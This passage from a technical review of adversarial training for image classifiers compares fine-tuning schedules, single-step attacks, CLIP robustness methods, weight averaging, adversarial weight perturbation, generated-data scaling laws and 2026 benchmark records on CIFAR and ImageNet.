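2. Train on PGD attacks for ten epochs with the Adam optimiser. The learning rate starts low, rises over the first few epochs and then falls fast.

The learning rate starts low so that the network does not forget what it learned from clean images when training on attacked ones begins. Raising the rate then lets the network learn the attacked images faster, and the quick drop lets it converge before it memorises them.

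To test the fast fall, they fine-tuned one pretrained PreAct ResNet-18 with six schedules that halved the learning rate every i epochs. Faster decay (smaller i) lowered robust training accuracy, which they show only as curves, but raised both clean and robust test accuracy. It therefore narrowed the gap and improved the network. But the learning rates over the whole run add up to at most 2i times the initial rate, so a small i practically ends training after a few epochs, and the benefit may be the same as that of early stopping. They did not test the low start separately.

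The table gives their comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ATTA is a fast method that reuses attacks from earlier epochs.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.2% | 51.7% | 486 |
| PGD-7 | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |
| Free, m = 8 | WideResNet-32-10 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| YOPO-5-3 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |
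| ATTA | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 |
| FGSM with random start | PreAct ResNet-18 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |

The baseline figures match those in the original papers, which used different hardware and networks. The tests also differ, since Jeddi and colleagues used PGD-20, while Wong and colleagues obtained the FGSM figure with 50 steps and ten restarts.

The PGD-7 baseline also makes fine-tuning look better than it is. Rice and colleagues' PGD-10 run on the same architecture peaked at 56.8% robust accuracy and ended at 48.6%. The fine-tuned model is therefore more robust than a network that has undergone robust overfitting. Compared with a network stopped early, the fine-tuned model has about five points lower robust accuracy and two points higher clean accuracy.

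On the other datasets, Jeddi and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved clean accuracy more reliably than robustness. Their fine-tuned CIFAR-100 network reached 23.3% robust accuracy, compared with 20.5% for PGD training on the same architecture and 25.9% for free training. On ImageNet at 2/255, fine-tuning a public ResNet-50 took 32 hours and gave 69.5% clean and 43.0% robust accuracy. PGD training took about 280 hours and gave 68.0% and 45.0%, while FGSM training took 12 hours and gave 61.0% and 43.5%. Jeddi and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack.

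Robust accuracy depended on the quality of the pretrained network. After the same fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 that had also been pretrained on about a billion loosely labelled images reached 50.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 7.5 points more than the standard ResNet-50.

### The cost of ordinary pretraining

The 486 minutes cover only the fine-tuning. Ordinary training of the same network took about 750 minutes on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning an already trained network takes about an eleventh of the time of PGD-7 training. Starting from scratch takes about 1,240 minutes in total, a little under a quarter of PGD-7's time and well above that of free training.

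Counting passes per image allows a comparison that doesn't depend on hardware. With a ten-step attack, ten epochs of fine-tuning take 110 passes, and 200 epochs of ordinary pretraining add 200. The total of 310 is far below the 1,155 passes of a PGD-10 run stopped at epoch 105. But it is about the same as the longer PGD-7 run by Wong and colleagues, which started from scratch and reached 50.7% robust accuracy on a smaller network. Fine-tuning clearly saves computation only when the pretrained network already exists.

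### Why a finished network can still adapt

These results seem to conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues, whose networks did worse when the switch to attacked images came after a learning-rate cut. The results probably differ because Gupta and colleagues kept the rate low after the switch, whereas Jeddi and colleagues raised it again.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) provide further evidence in *Adversarial Robustness*. They pretrained networks until the learning rate had fallen almost to zero, then began adversarial fine-tuning at a rate of 0.1, and the networks became robust. Nobody has directly tested the effect of raising the rate by fine-tuning the same converged network on attacked images with and without the increase.

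A higher learning rate is not always enough when the task changes as well. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained networks on five small datasets, each with new classes. With attacks at full radius from the start, the networks took a long time to begin learning the new task, and the final networks were worse when the delay was longer. In 50-epoch runs at a radius of 4/255, clean validation accuracy first passed 5% at around epoch 10 on Caltech256 (everyday objects), around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft.

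Their remedy is to raise the radius gradually. At epoch t, the training radius is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon\cdot\min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{t-12}{25}\Big)\Big)$$

The network trains on clean images for 12 epochs, then on attacks whose radius increases until epoch 37, and then at the full attack radius for the rest of the run. Switching directly from clean images to the full radius made validation accuracy fall back to its initial value, and it recovered only if the clean phase was short. Jeddi and colleagues made a similar switch without this problem, perhaps because they kept the same images and classes and started at a low learning rate.

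The rising radius saves some computation too. With seven attack steps, 50 epochs at full radius take 400 passes per image. If the first 12 epochs skip the attack, the total is 316.

### Ordinary and robust starting points

The pretrained network can itself be robust. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared pretraining with and without adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10. They pretrained part of a ResNet-50 on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, then trained the whole network with PGD-10. The table gives the range over three pretraining tasks.

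| Start | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Fine-tuning epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 84.7% | 47.2% | 99 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 85.2–86.7% | 50.4–51.0% | 45–60 |
| Robust pretraining | 84.5–86.0% | 49.6–51.1% | 46–50 |

They credit robust pretraining with speeding up fine-tuning, but ordinary pretraining sped it up about as much without needing attacks. The three-point gain over starting from random weights may partly reflect robust overfitting, because they chose checkpoints by clean accuracy, which can keep rising while robustness falls. For the network that started from random weights, this selected epoch 99.

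Fine-tuning all the weights of a robustly pretrained network on clean images, with no adversarial examples, reduced its robust accuracy to zero.

Starting from a robust pretrained model helps much more on small datasets with new classes. The table gives the robust accuracy that Ngnawé and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, under a ten-step Auto-PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

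| Dataset | Ordinary start, fixed radius | Ordinary start, rising radius | Robust start, fixed radius | Robust start, rising radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4.5% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Cars | 43.2% | 57.7% | 68.4% | 63.9% |
| Caltech256 | 61.5% | 61.5% | 67.1% | 66.9% |

Increasing the radius during fine-tuning raised the ordinarily pretrained network's clean accuracy on Aircraft from 7.6% to 78.4%. It raised the robustly pretrained network's clean accuracy by only two or three points and made it less robust. Even with the better schedule, the ordinarily pretrained network was 6 to 24 points less robust than the robustly pretrained one, probably because robust features take many examples to learn. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but these datasets have far fewer, so more of the robustness has to come from pretraining.

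Ngnawé and colleagues report that robust overfitting was negligible over their 50 epochs, so they used the final networks.

Starting from a robust pretrained network saves compute if the network already exists, and several robust ImageNet networks are public. Producing a new one requires adversarial training on over a million images, which is the kind of computation that fine-tuning was supposed to avoid. A single epoch of this training covers more images than 20 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The extra compute makes sense if many later tasks share the same network.

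### Single-step fine-tuning

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, tested whether FGSM could replace PGD-7 in fine-tuning. They used a standard vision transformer and a Swin transformer, which applies attention within small windows of the image. Both networks were public and had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255.

They fine-tuned on five datasets in four ways: updating all the weights, only the final classification layer (linear probing), only the bias terms, or only small added layers called adapters. On the Swin transformer, robust accuracy with FGSM was on average 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, while clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher. FGSM took a quarter of the time, as expected from using two passes instead of eight. On the standard vision transformer, robust accuracy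 was on average 1.85 points lower at 8/255.

These figures are the highest accuracy under PGD-10 during each run, so they would not show a late collapse. Zhao and Bagchi's training curves show no such collapse for the Swin transformer on Caltech256 at either radius. Under AutoAttack, run on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, FGSM training was within half a point of PGD training on average.

At these radii, plain FGSM avoided catastrophic overfitting without a random start, and GradAlign took 51% longer without improving average robustness. Zhao and Bagchi attribute the lack of overfitting to the robust starting weights. A network with such weights already resists multi-step attacks, so its loss is probably smooth around each image, and FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD. They also suggest that updating fewer weights limits how far the features can move towards a collapsed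 state.

The results on Caltech256 fit the second idea. The collapse returned at 12/255 with full fine-tuning, at 16/255 with adapters and at 24/255 with bias-term tuning, while linear probing stayed stable even at 32/255. The fully fine-tuned network's best checkpoint was only 3.2 points behind PGD at 12/255, but 10 points behind at 16/255.

The role of the robust starting weights is less certain. Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with FGSM at 8/255, and it collapsed, but that network differs from the Swin transformer in both architecture and starting weights. Fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained Swin transformer with FGSM would separate the two effects. They also did not report robust accuracy on the training images, so the effect of FGSM on the robust generalisation gap is unknown.

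### Overfitting in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images paired with text. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. It can therefore recognise classes without training on labelled examples of them. Adversarial fine-tuning can damage this ability.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, measured the loss of clean accuracy at a small perturbation radius of 1/255. They fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet with an existing method, TeCoA, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. Average robust accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 17.4% to 27.0%, but average clean accuracy fell from 60.0% to 47.0%.

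Their own method, PMG-AFT, keeps the network close to the original through two penalties:

$$L=\ell_{\text{attacked}}+\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}})+\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}})$$

P_adv and P_orig are the class probabilities that the tuned network and the original CLIP, respectively, give for the same attacked image, and P_clean is the tuned network's class probabilities for the clean image. PMG-AFT recovered most of the lost clean accuracy, reaching 55.7%, and raised robust accuracy to 32.0%. Under AutoAttack, average robust accuracy was 10.3% for TeCoA and 17.9% for PMG-AFT. Each epoch took 54% longer. On Tiny-ImageNet, the tuning dataset, robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 19.3% to 14.8%, so the method gave up some robustness there to gain more on other datasets.

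Prompt tuning changes much less of the model, because it freezes the network and learns a few vectors that replace the words around the class name. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that robustness to attack can still become too specialised. They started from a CLIP model already made robust with TeCoA. They split each of 11 datasets into seen and new classes, tuned prompts on 16 images per seen class and tested on other images from both groups. The table gives average robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255.

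| Model | Seen classes | New classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before prompt tuning | 14.6% | 16.1% | −1.5 points |
| Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning | 27.4% | 11.0% | 16.4 points |
| ADAPT (their method) | 27.5% | 15.7% | 11.8 points |

They call this failure "robust generalization overfitting", but the table compares test images of seen classes with test images of new ones. Neither group contains images used in training, so the difference between them is not the robust generalisation gap.

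In a run on Caltech101, another set of everyday objects, the robust loss rose steadily on new classes but stayed stable throughout on test images of seen classes, so there was no ordinary robust overfitting. Early stopping based on held-out images of the seen classes would have missed the problem. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues found a robust gap between seen and new classes at every learning rate they tried from 0.001 to 0.004 and every duration from 50 to 200 epochs, though its size varied.

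They blame shortcuts, which are features that help resist attacks on the seen classes but not on others. ADAPT trains decoy prompts to pick up these shortcuts, then pushes the main prompt away from the decoys while keeping it close to a handwritten prompt. Removing the handwritten prompt's constraint did the most harm, lowering robust accuracy on new classes from 15.7% to 12.5%, while removing the decoys lowered it to 14.8%. Even with the full method, the model was slightly less robust on new classes than before any prompt tuning.

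## Weight averaging, weight perturbation and extra data

Training schedules that use less compute weaken the attack, reuse its computation or run it less often. Other methods run a full PGD attack at every step and add something else, such as weight averaging, an attack on the weights, or many more images. Lower-compute schedules have to be judged against what these additions achieve.

### Weight averaging

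Each update uses only a small batch of images, so the weights keep jumping around even after training has settled. Weight averaging smooths out the jumps. It keeps a second copy of the weights, $\bar w$, and after every update sets

$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w+(1-\tau)\,w$$

Training continues from the current weights w, and the averaged copy is the finished network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which reports the largest experiments on adversarial training to date, used τ = 0.995. At that value, the influence of any one set of weights halves every 138 updates, or about a third of an epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. If the jumps were independent, averaging would shrink their standard deviation to 5% of its original size, but neighbouring updates are strongly correlated, so the real reduction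 is smaller.

Weight averaging needs no extra passes. In the FastAT Benchmark, it raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 points, from 44.3%, and added one minute to training. The gain might be smaller over a stronger baseline, since PGD-10 training of a similar network reached about 47% in Lin's experiments.

Averaging may work because it reduces the random spread of the weights, as a learning-rate cut does in Xu and Zhang's account, but without letting the network move into steeper regions of the loss. The benchmark doesn't show whether averaging also narrows the robust generalisation gap.

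### Sharpness of the loss during training

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) came out of a study of how the loss changes as a network's weights change. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) moved the weights along a random direction, ran a new PGD attack at each point and recorded the loss. If the loss rises quickly, the loss surface is sharp. Two earlier studies had reused attacks built for the original weights and found no clear link between its sharpness and generalisation. Such attacks are weaker against the changed network, so they make the surface look flatter than it is.

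Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a piecewise learning rate. The robust generalisation gap was small and the loss surface was flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The gap then widened as the surface grew sharper, and the network ended with 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images.

The same thing happened under smoother schedules, but later in the run. The gap passed 10 points at about epoch 120 with a cosine schedule and at about epoch 175 with a cyclic one. The paper prints learning rates of 0.34 and 0.16 for those epochs, but its own formulas give about 0.035 and 0.042. The calculated rates are close, which supports Rice and colleagues' suggestion that overfitting starts once the learning rate falls below some threshold.

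Wu and colleagues also found that TRADES, early stopping and training with extra data gave flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than ordinary PGD training. Early stopping gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap but not the best robust test accuracy, because robust training accuracy was only about 60% when training stopped.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

AWP trains the network to keep its loss low even after a small harmful change v to its weights:

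$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

Here l stands for a layer, and γ limits the change to each layer as a share of the layer's own size, typically 0.5% or 1%. An absolute limit would mean little, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves a ReLU network's output the same. Each update has four steps:

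1. Attack the batch with PGD-10 as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights, and move each layer uphill until the change reaches its limit.
3. Compute the gradient again at the changed weights, using the same attacked images.
4. Undo the change and update the original weights with the gradient from step 3.

Two valleys with losses ½x² and 50x², where x is the distance from the bottom, show why this favours flat regions. If v can move the weights 0.1 from the bottom, the loss rises by 0.005 in the first valley and 0.5 in the second. The flat valley would therefore have the lower AWP loss even if its minimum were 0.4 higher.

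AWP's extra gradient raises the number of passes per batch from 11 to 12, and Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time. Random weight changes had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss surface as much as AWP did, and the network then trained poorly.

The table gives robust test accuracy under PGD-20 for a PreAct ResNet-18.

| Dataset and limit | PGD training, best | With AWP, best | PGD training, final | With AWP, final |
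|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.4% | 59.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.8% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.2% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.2% | 30.7% | 20.8% | 30.3% |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, AWP reduced the gap in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints from 8.4 points to 0.7. It also raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 2.6 points, while mixup, cutout and weight penalties did not improve it in the same comparison. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 85.6% to 82.0%.

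Wu and colleagues show robust training accuracy under AWP only as curves. The gap shrank steadily as γ grew, but at γ = 2% robust accuracy fell on both the training and test sets. A moderate γ therefore improves generalisation, while a large one narrows the gap by fitting the training set less well.

The gains under AutoAttack are smaller on larger networks. The first two rows of this table are for a WideResNet-34-10, and the others are for a WideResNet-28-10.

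| Training on CIFAR-10 | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning after pretraining on other data | 54.9% | 57.4% |
| Extra images with pseudo-labels | 59.5% | 60.1% |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) helped least when the network was also trained on extra images, perhaps because those images had already removed much of the overfitting that AWP prevents.

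### Whether flatness explains the gain

Wu and colleagues support AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, in which the gap depends on how much random changes to the weights raise the loss. The bound also has a term for the size of those changes, which they treat as a constant. For a network with 11 million weights and random changes as large as AWP's at γ = 0.5%, that constant is about 8,000. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is too loose to limit the gap in real networks.

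The experimental evidence for flatness is also weaker than it first appeared. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, loss, number of attack steps, batch size, data augmentation, extra data, early stopping and use of AWP. They checked which measurements on the training set correlated with the gap under PGD-10. Their rank correlation is 1 if the gap always increases with the measurement and −1 if it always decreases.

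Sharpness on attacked images, defined as the rise in loss under the worst small change to the weights, had a correlation of −0.22 with the robust generalisation gap, so sharper networks had slightly smaller gaps. The pool includes networks trained without attacks, which have almost no gap because PGD fools them on both training and test images. Among networks trained with the same method, the correlation averaged −0.07.

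The best predictors of the gap measured how well the network fitted its attacked training images. The loss on those images had a correlation of −0.78 with the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore also grouped networks with similar losses, and within these groups the correlation between sharpness and the gap was only 0.05. This comes close to the test that would separate curvature from memorisation as explanations of the gap, and the result favours memorisation. In a single run, sharpness and the gap may grow together only because both increase as the network fits its training set.

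AWP still raises robust accuracy on test images. It may do so by making attacked images harder to memorise, which would fit Xu and Zhang's finding that AWP leaves the training loss higher.

### Unlabelled images

More training data makes memorisation harder, and much of that data doesn't need human labels. Robust self-training, a 2019 method by Carmon and colleagues, first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images. That network then assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to a large set of unlabelled images, and a new network trains adversarially on both sets.

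Pseudo-labels can be good enough for robust training because ordinary classification needs fewer examples than robust classification. In the worked case of the Gaussian model, a classifier trained on one labelled example could correctly label 39 others, and averaging all 40 would give 99% robust accuracy.

In Wu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, robust self-training reached 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.4 points above TRADES, which used a deeper network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.7% for TRADES. AWP, by contrast, lowered clean accuracy in some of the cases where it improved robustness.

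Adding images often lengthens training too, which could explain part of the improvement. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, kept the computation fixed by training on smaller datasets for proportionally more epochs. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about 5 points of robust accuracy, while extra computation alone helped much less and had diminishing returns.

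This is close to the experiment that would distinguish the stability account from memorisation, and the benefit of more data at a fixed number of steps again favours memorisation. But instead of adversarial training, Prach and Lampert used networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy. They also used a small ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

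They also found a reason CIFAR-10 is so much harder to classify robustly. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. A robust network can't rely on such faint patterns, because a small attack can overwrite them.

### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Researchers can train one on the CIFAR-10 training images and then generate as many new labelled images as they like. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match perfectly. One of the generators that Bartoldson and colleagues used had an FID of 35.5 with five steps per image and 1.8 with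 twenty.

They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using PGD-10 and the TRADES loss. Training used nearly every image only once. In the run with 5 million images, for example, about 120,000 were used twice.

Training on each image once leaves little opportunity for memorisation, but the network can still do worse on real images than on generated ones. The total difference has two parts:

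$$\text{train}_{\text{gen}}-\text{test}_{\text{real}}=\big(\text{train}_{\text{gen}}-\text{new}_{\text{gen}}\big)+\big(\text{new}_{\text{gen}}-\text{test}_{\text{real}}\big)$$

The terms are robust accuracies on generated training images, new generated images and real test images. The first bracket is the robust generalisation gap on generated images, and the second is the mismatch between generated and real images. If the three accuracies were 80%, 79% and 74%, for example, the gap would be 1 point and the mismatch 5 points. Extra generated images can shrink the gap, but shrinking the mismatch requires a better generator.

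The most robust network, a WideResNet-94-16, processed 500 million images, counting repeats. One in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, so each of the 50,000 real training images appeared about 1,250 times. The rest came from a set of 300 million generated images, each used up to twice. The network had plenty of opportunity to memorise the real images, but repetition isn't essential for high robustness, since another network trained only on generated images, seeing each one once, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

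The generators learned from CIFAR-10's own training images, so they add computation but no new photographs. The improvement therefore shows that earlier methods achieved much less robustness than is possible with 50,000 images, regardless of the minimum number of examples robustness may require.

### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to their runs that predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the FID:

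$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss from limited network size, the second is the loss from limited data, and the third remains however large both become. Each image appears only once in training, so D also measures training length, and the second term includes the effect of stopping too soon. The linear formula 1.2575 − 0.7496L converts the loss L to robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

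With 500 million images, an FID of 1.65 and about 365 million weights, roughly the size of the WideResNet-94-16, the formula predicts a robust error of 26.4%. It divides up as follows:

| Source of robust error | Predicted contribution |
|---|---|
| Remains even with perfect images and unlimited scale | 10.2 points |
| Mismatch between generated and real images | 6.1 points |
| Limited number of images | 5.6 points |
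| Limited network size | 4.4 points |

The measured error under AutoAttack was 26.3%. The division is only approximate, because this network trained on some generated images twice and also on real images, but it suggests that the mismatch now matters about as much as the number of images.

The formula can also be used to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good generated images, the two should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it trained on. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. It also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image.

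The WideResNet-94-16 reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, and training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, each training step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, nine times an ordinary step. Counting passes gives eleven times instead, and their figure is lower because the attack doesn't need gradients for the weights. Neither count includes generating the images.

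### The predicted plateau near 90%

With perfect generated images and unlimited scale, the formula's loss levels off at 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. With the best generator they used, the limit is about 84%. The 90% figure is a long extrapolation, and a second formula they fitted gives about 87% instead. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of 2024.

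They suspected that some attacked images no longer show the class on their label. To check, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. Assuming correct answers on all the remaining images, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, and GPT-4's would be 85.3%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images, or 7% of the test set, to be invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. An attack on a robust network can apparently add visible features of another class, even at 8/255, a radius meant to leave the correct label unchanged. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

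The close match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three people who knew the study's purpose. It also measures how people respond to attacks designed to fool a network rather than a person. The scaling formula was fitted to test results that included invalid images, so the plateau it predicts may partly reflect them.

### More data without adversarial training

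Larger datasets improve robustness much less when training doesn't include attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images with colour shifts, geometric masks, added objects, corruptions and changes of artistic style, then measured how often this made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly before.

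The success rate of these changes was 3.2 points lower for models trained on ten times as much data. But larger models usually train on larger datasets, and when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, the benefit of ten times the data fell to 0.5 points, compared with 12.5 points for ten times the model size. Careful selection of images seemed to matter more than their number. The best model, trained on 142 million curated images, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

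The study provides little evidence about the robust generalisation gap, because most of its models had no adversarial training and the changes were not limited to a small fixed radius. But it confounds data with model size, a problem that can also affect comparisons of published robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues avoided the problem by varying network size and dataset size separately.

### The best published results in 2026

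The records on RobustBench are about two years old. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a survey of the leaderboard, found no model newer than 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on CIFAR-10 in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). The last column of the table gives the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
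|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, generated images | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, generated images | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse | 62.12% | not listed |

MeanSparse, a component added after training, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. RobustBench records a stronger attack that removes MeanSparse's apparent gain on both CIFAR datasets. Bunzel takes the ImageNet figure from AutoAttack alone, so it may also be a point or two too high. The ImageNet network's clean accuracy is 78.8%, about 12 points below that of the best ordinary network.

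### Gain per unit of computation

The table compares these additions with single-step training on CIFAR-10. The first two and last two rows come from the FastAT Benchmark and from Wu and colleagues, and the middle row follows from the scaling formula.

| Change | Training computation | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Add weight averaging to PGD training | about 1% more | +6.2 points |
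| Replace averaged PGD training with N-FGSM | 73% less | −2.7 points |
| Double the computation for the WideResNet-94-16 | 100% more | about +0.8 points |
| Add AWP to PGD training | about 8% more | +1.4 points |
| Add AWP to TRADES | about 8% more | +3.1 points |

Weight averaging improves robustness by far the most for the compute it needs. The single-step methods in the benchmark also use it, but it can't stop plain FGSM training from collapsing.

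AWP adds proportionally more computation when training uses single-step attacks. Its extra pass raises the number of passes per weight update from two to three with FGSM, a 50% increase, but only from 11 to 12 with PGD-10. Kim and colleagues released models trained with single-step attacks, both with and without AWP and extra data. Comparing these models under AutoAttack would show whether adding AWP to single-step training is worth the extra computation.

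Generated images can help even without longer training. A WideResNet-34-10 has about 46 million weights, and 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 process 10 million images. If these were all different generated images, the formula predicts about 62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53% for TRADES on the real images. Some of the difference comes from the weight averaging and other settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used. Generating 10 million images at 20 steps each takes at least 200 million runs of the generator, while training takes about 270 million forward computations of the classifier. Reusing published images avoids most of the computation for generating them.

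Single-step attacks could reduce the compute needed to train on such large datasets. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, going from ten attack steps to one reduces a TRADES update from 27 forward computations to nine. The same compute would then cover 30 million images instead of 10 million, and the formula predicts that this would add about 3 points.

N-FGSM scores 2.7 points lower than averaged PGD training in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, Lin measured a gap of only 1.1 points under AutoAttack, with N-FGSM at 22.7% and PGD-10 at 23.8%. Single-step training on three times as many images might therefore match or slightly beat PGD-10, if it doesn't collapse during the longer run. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps throughout, so they didn't test this.
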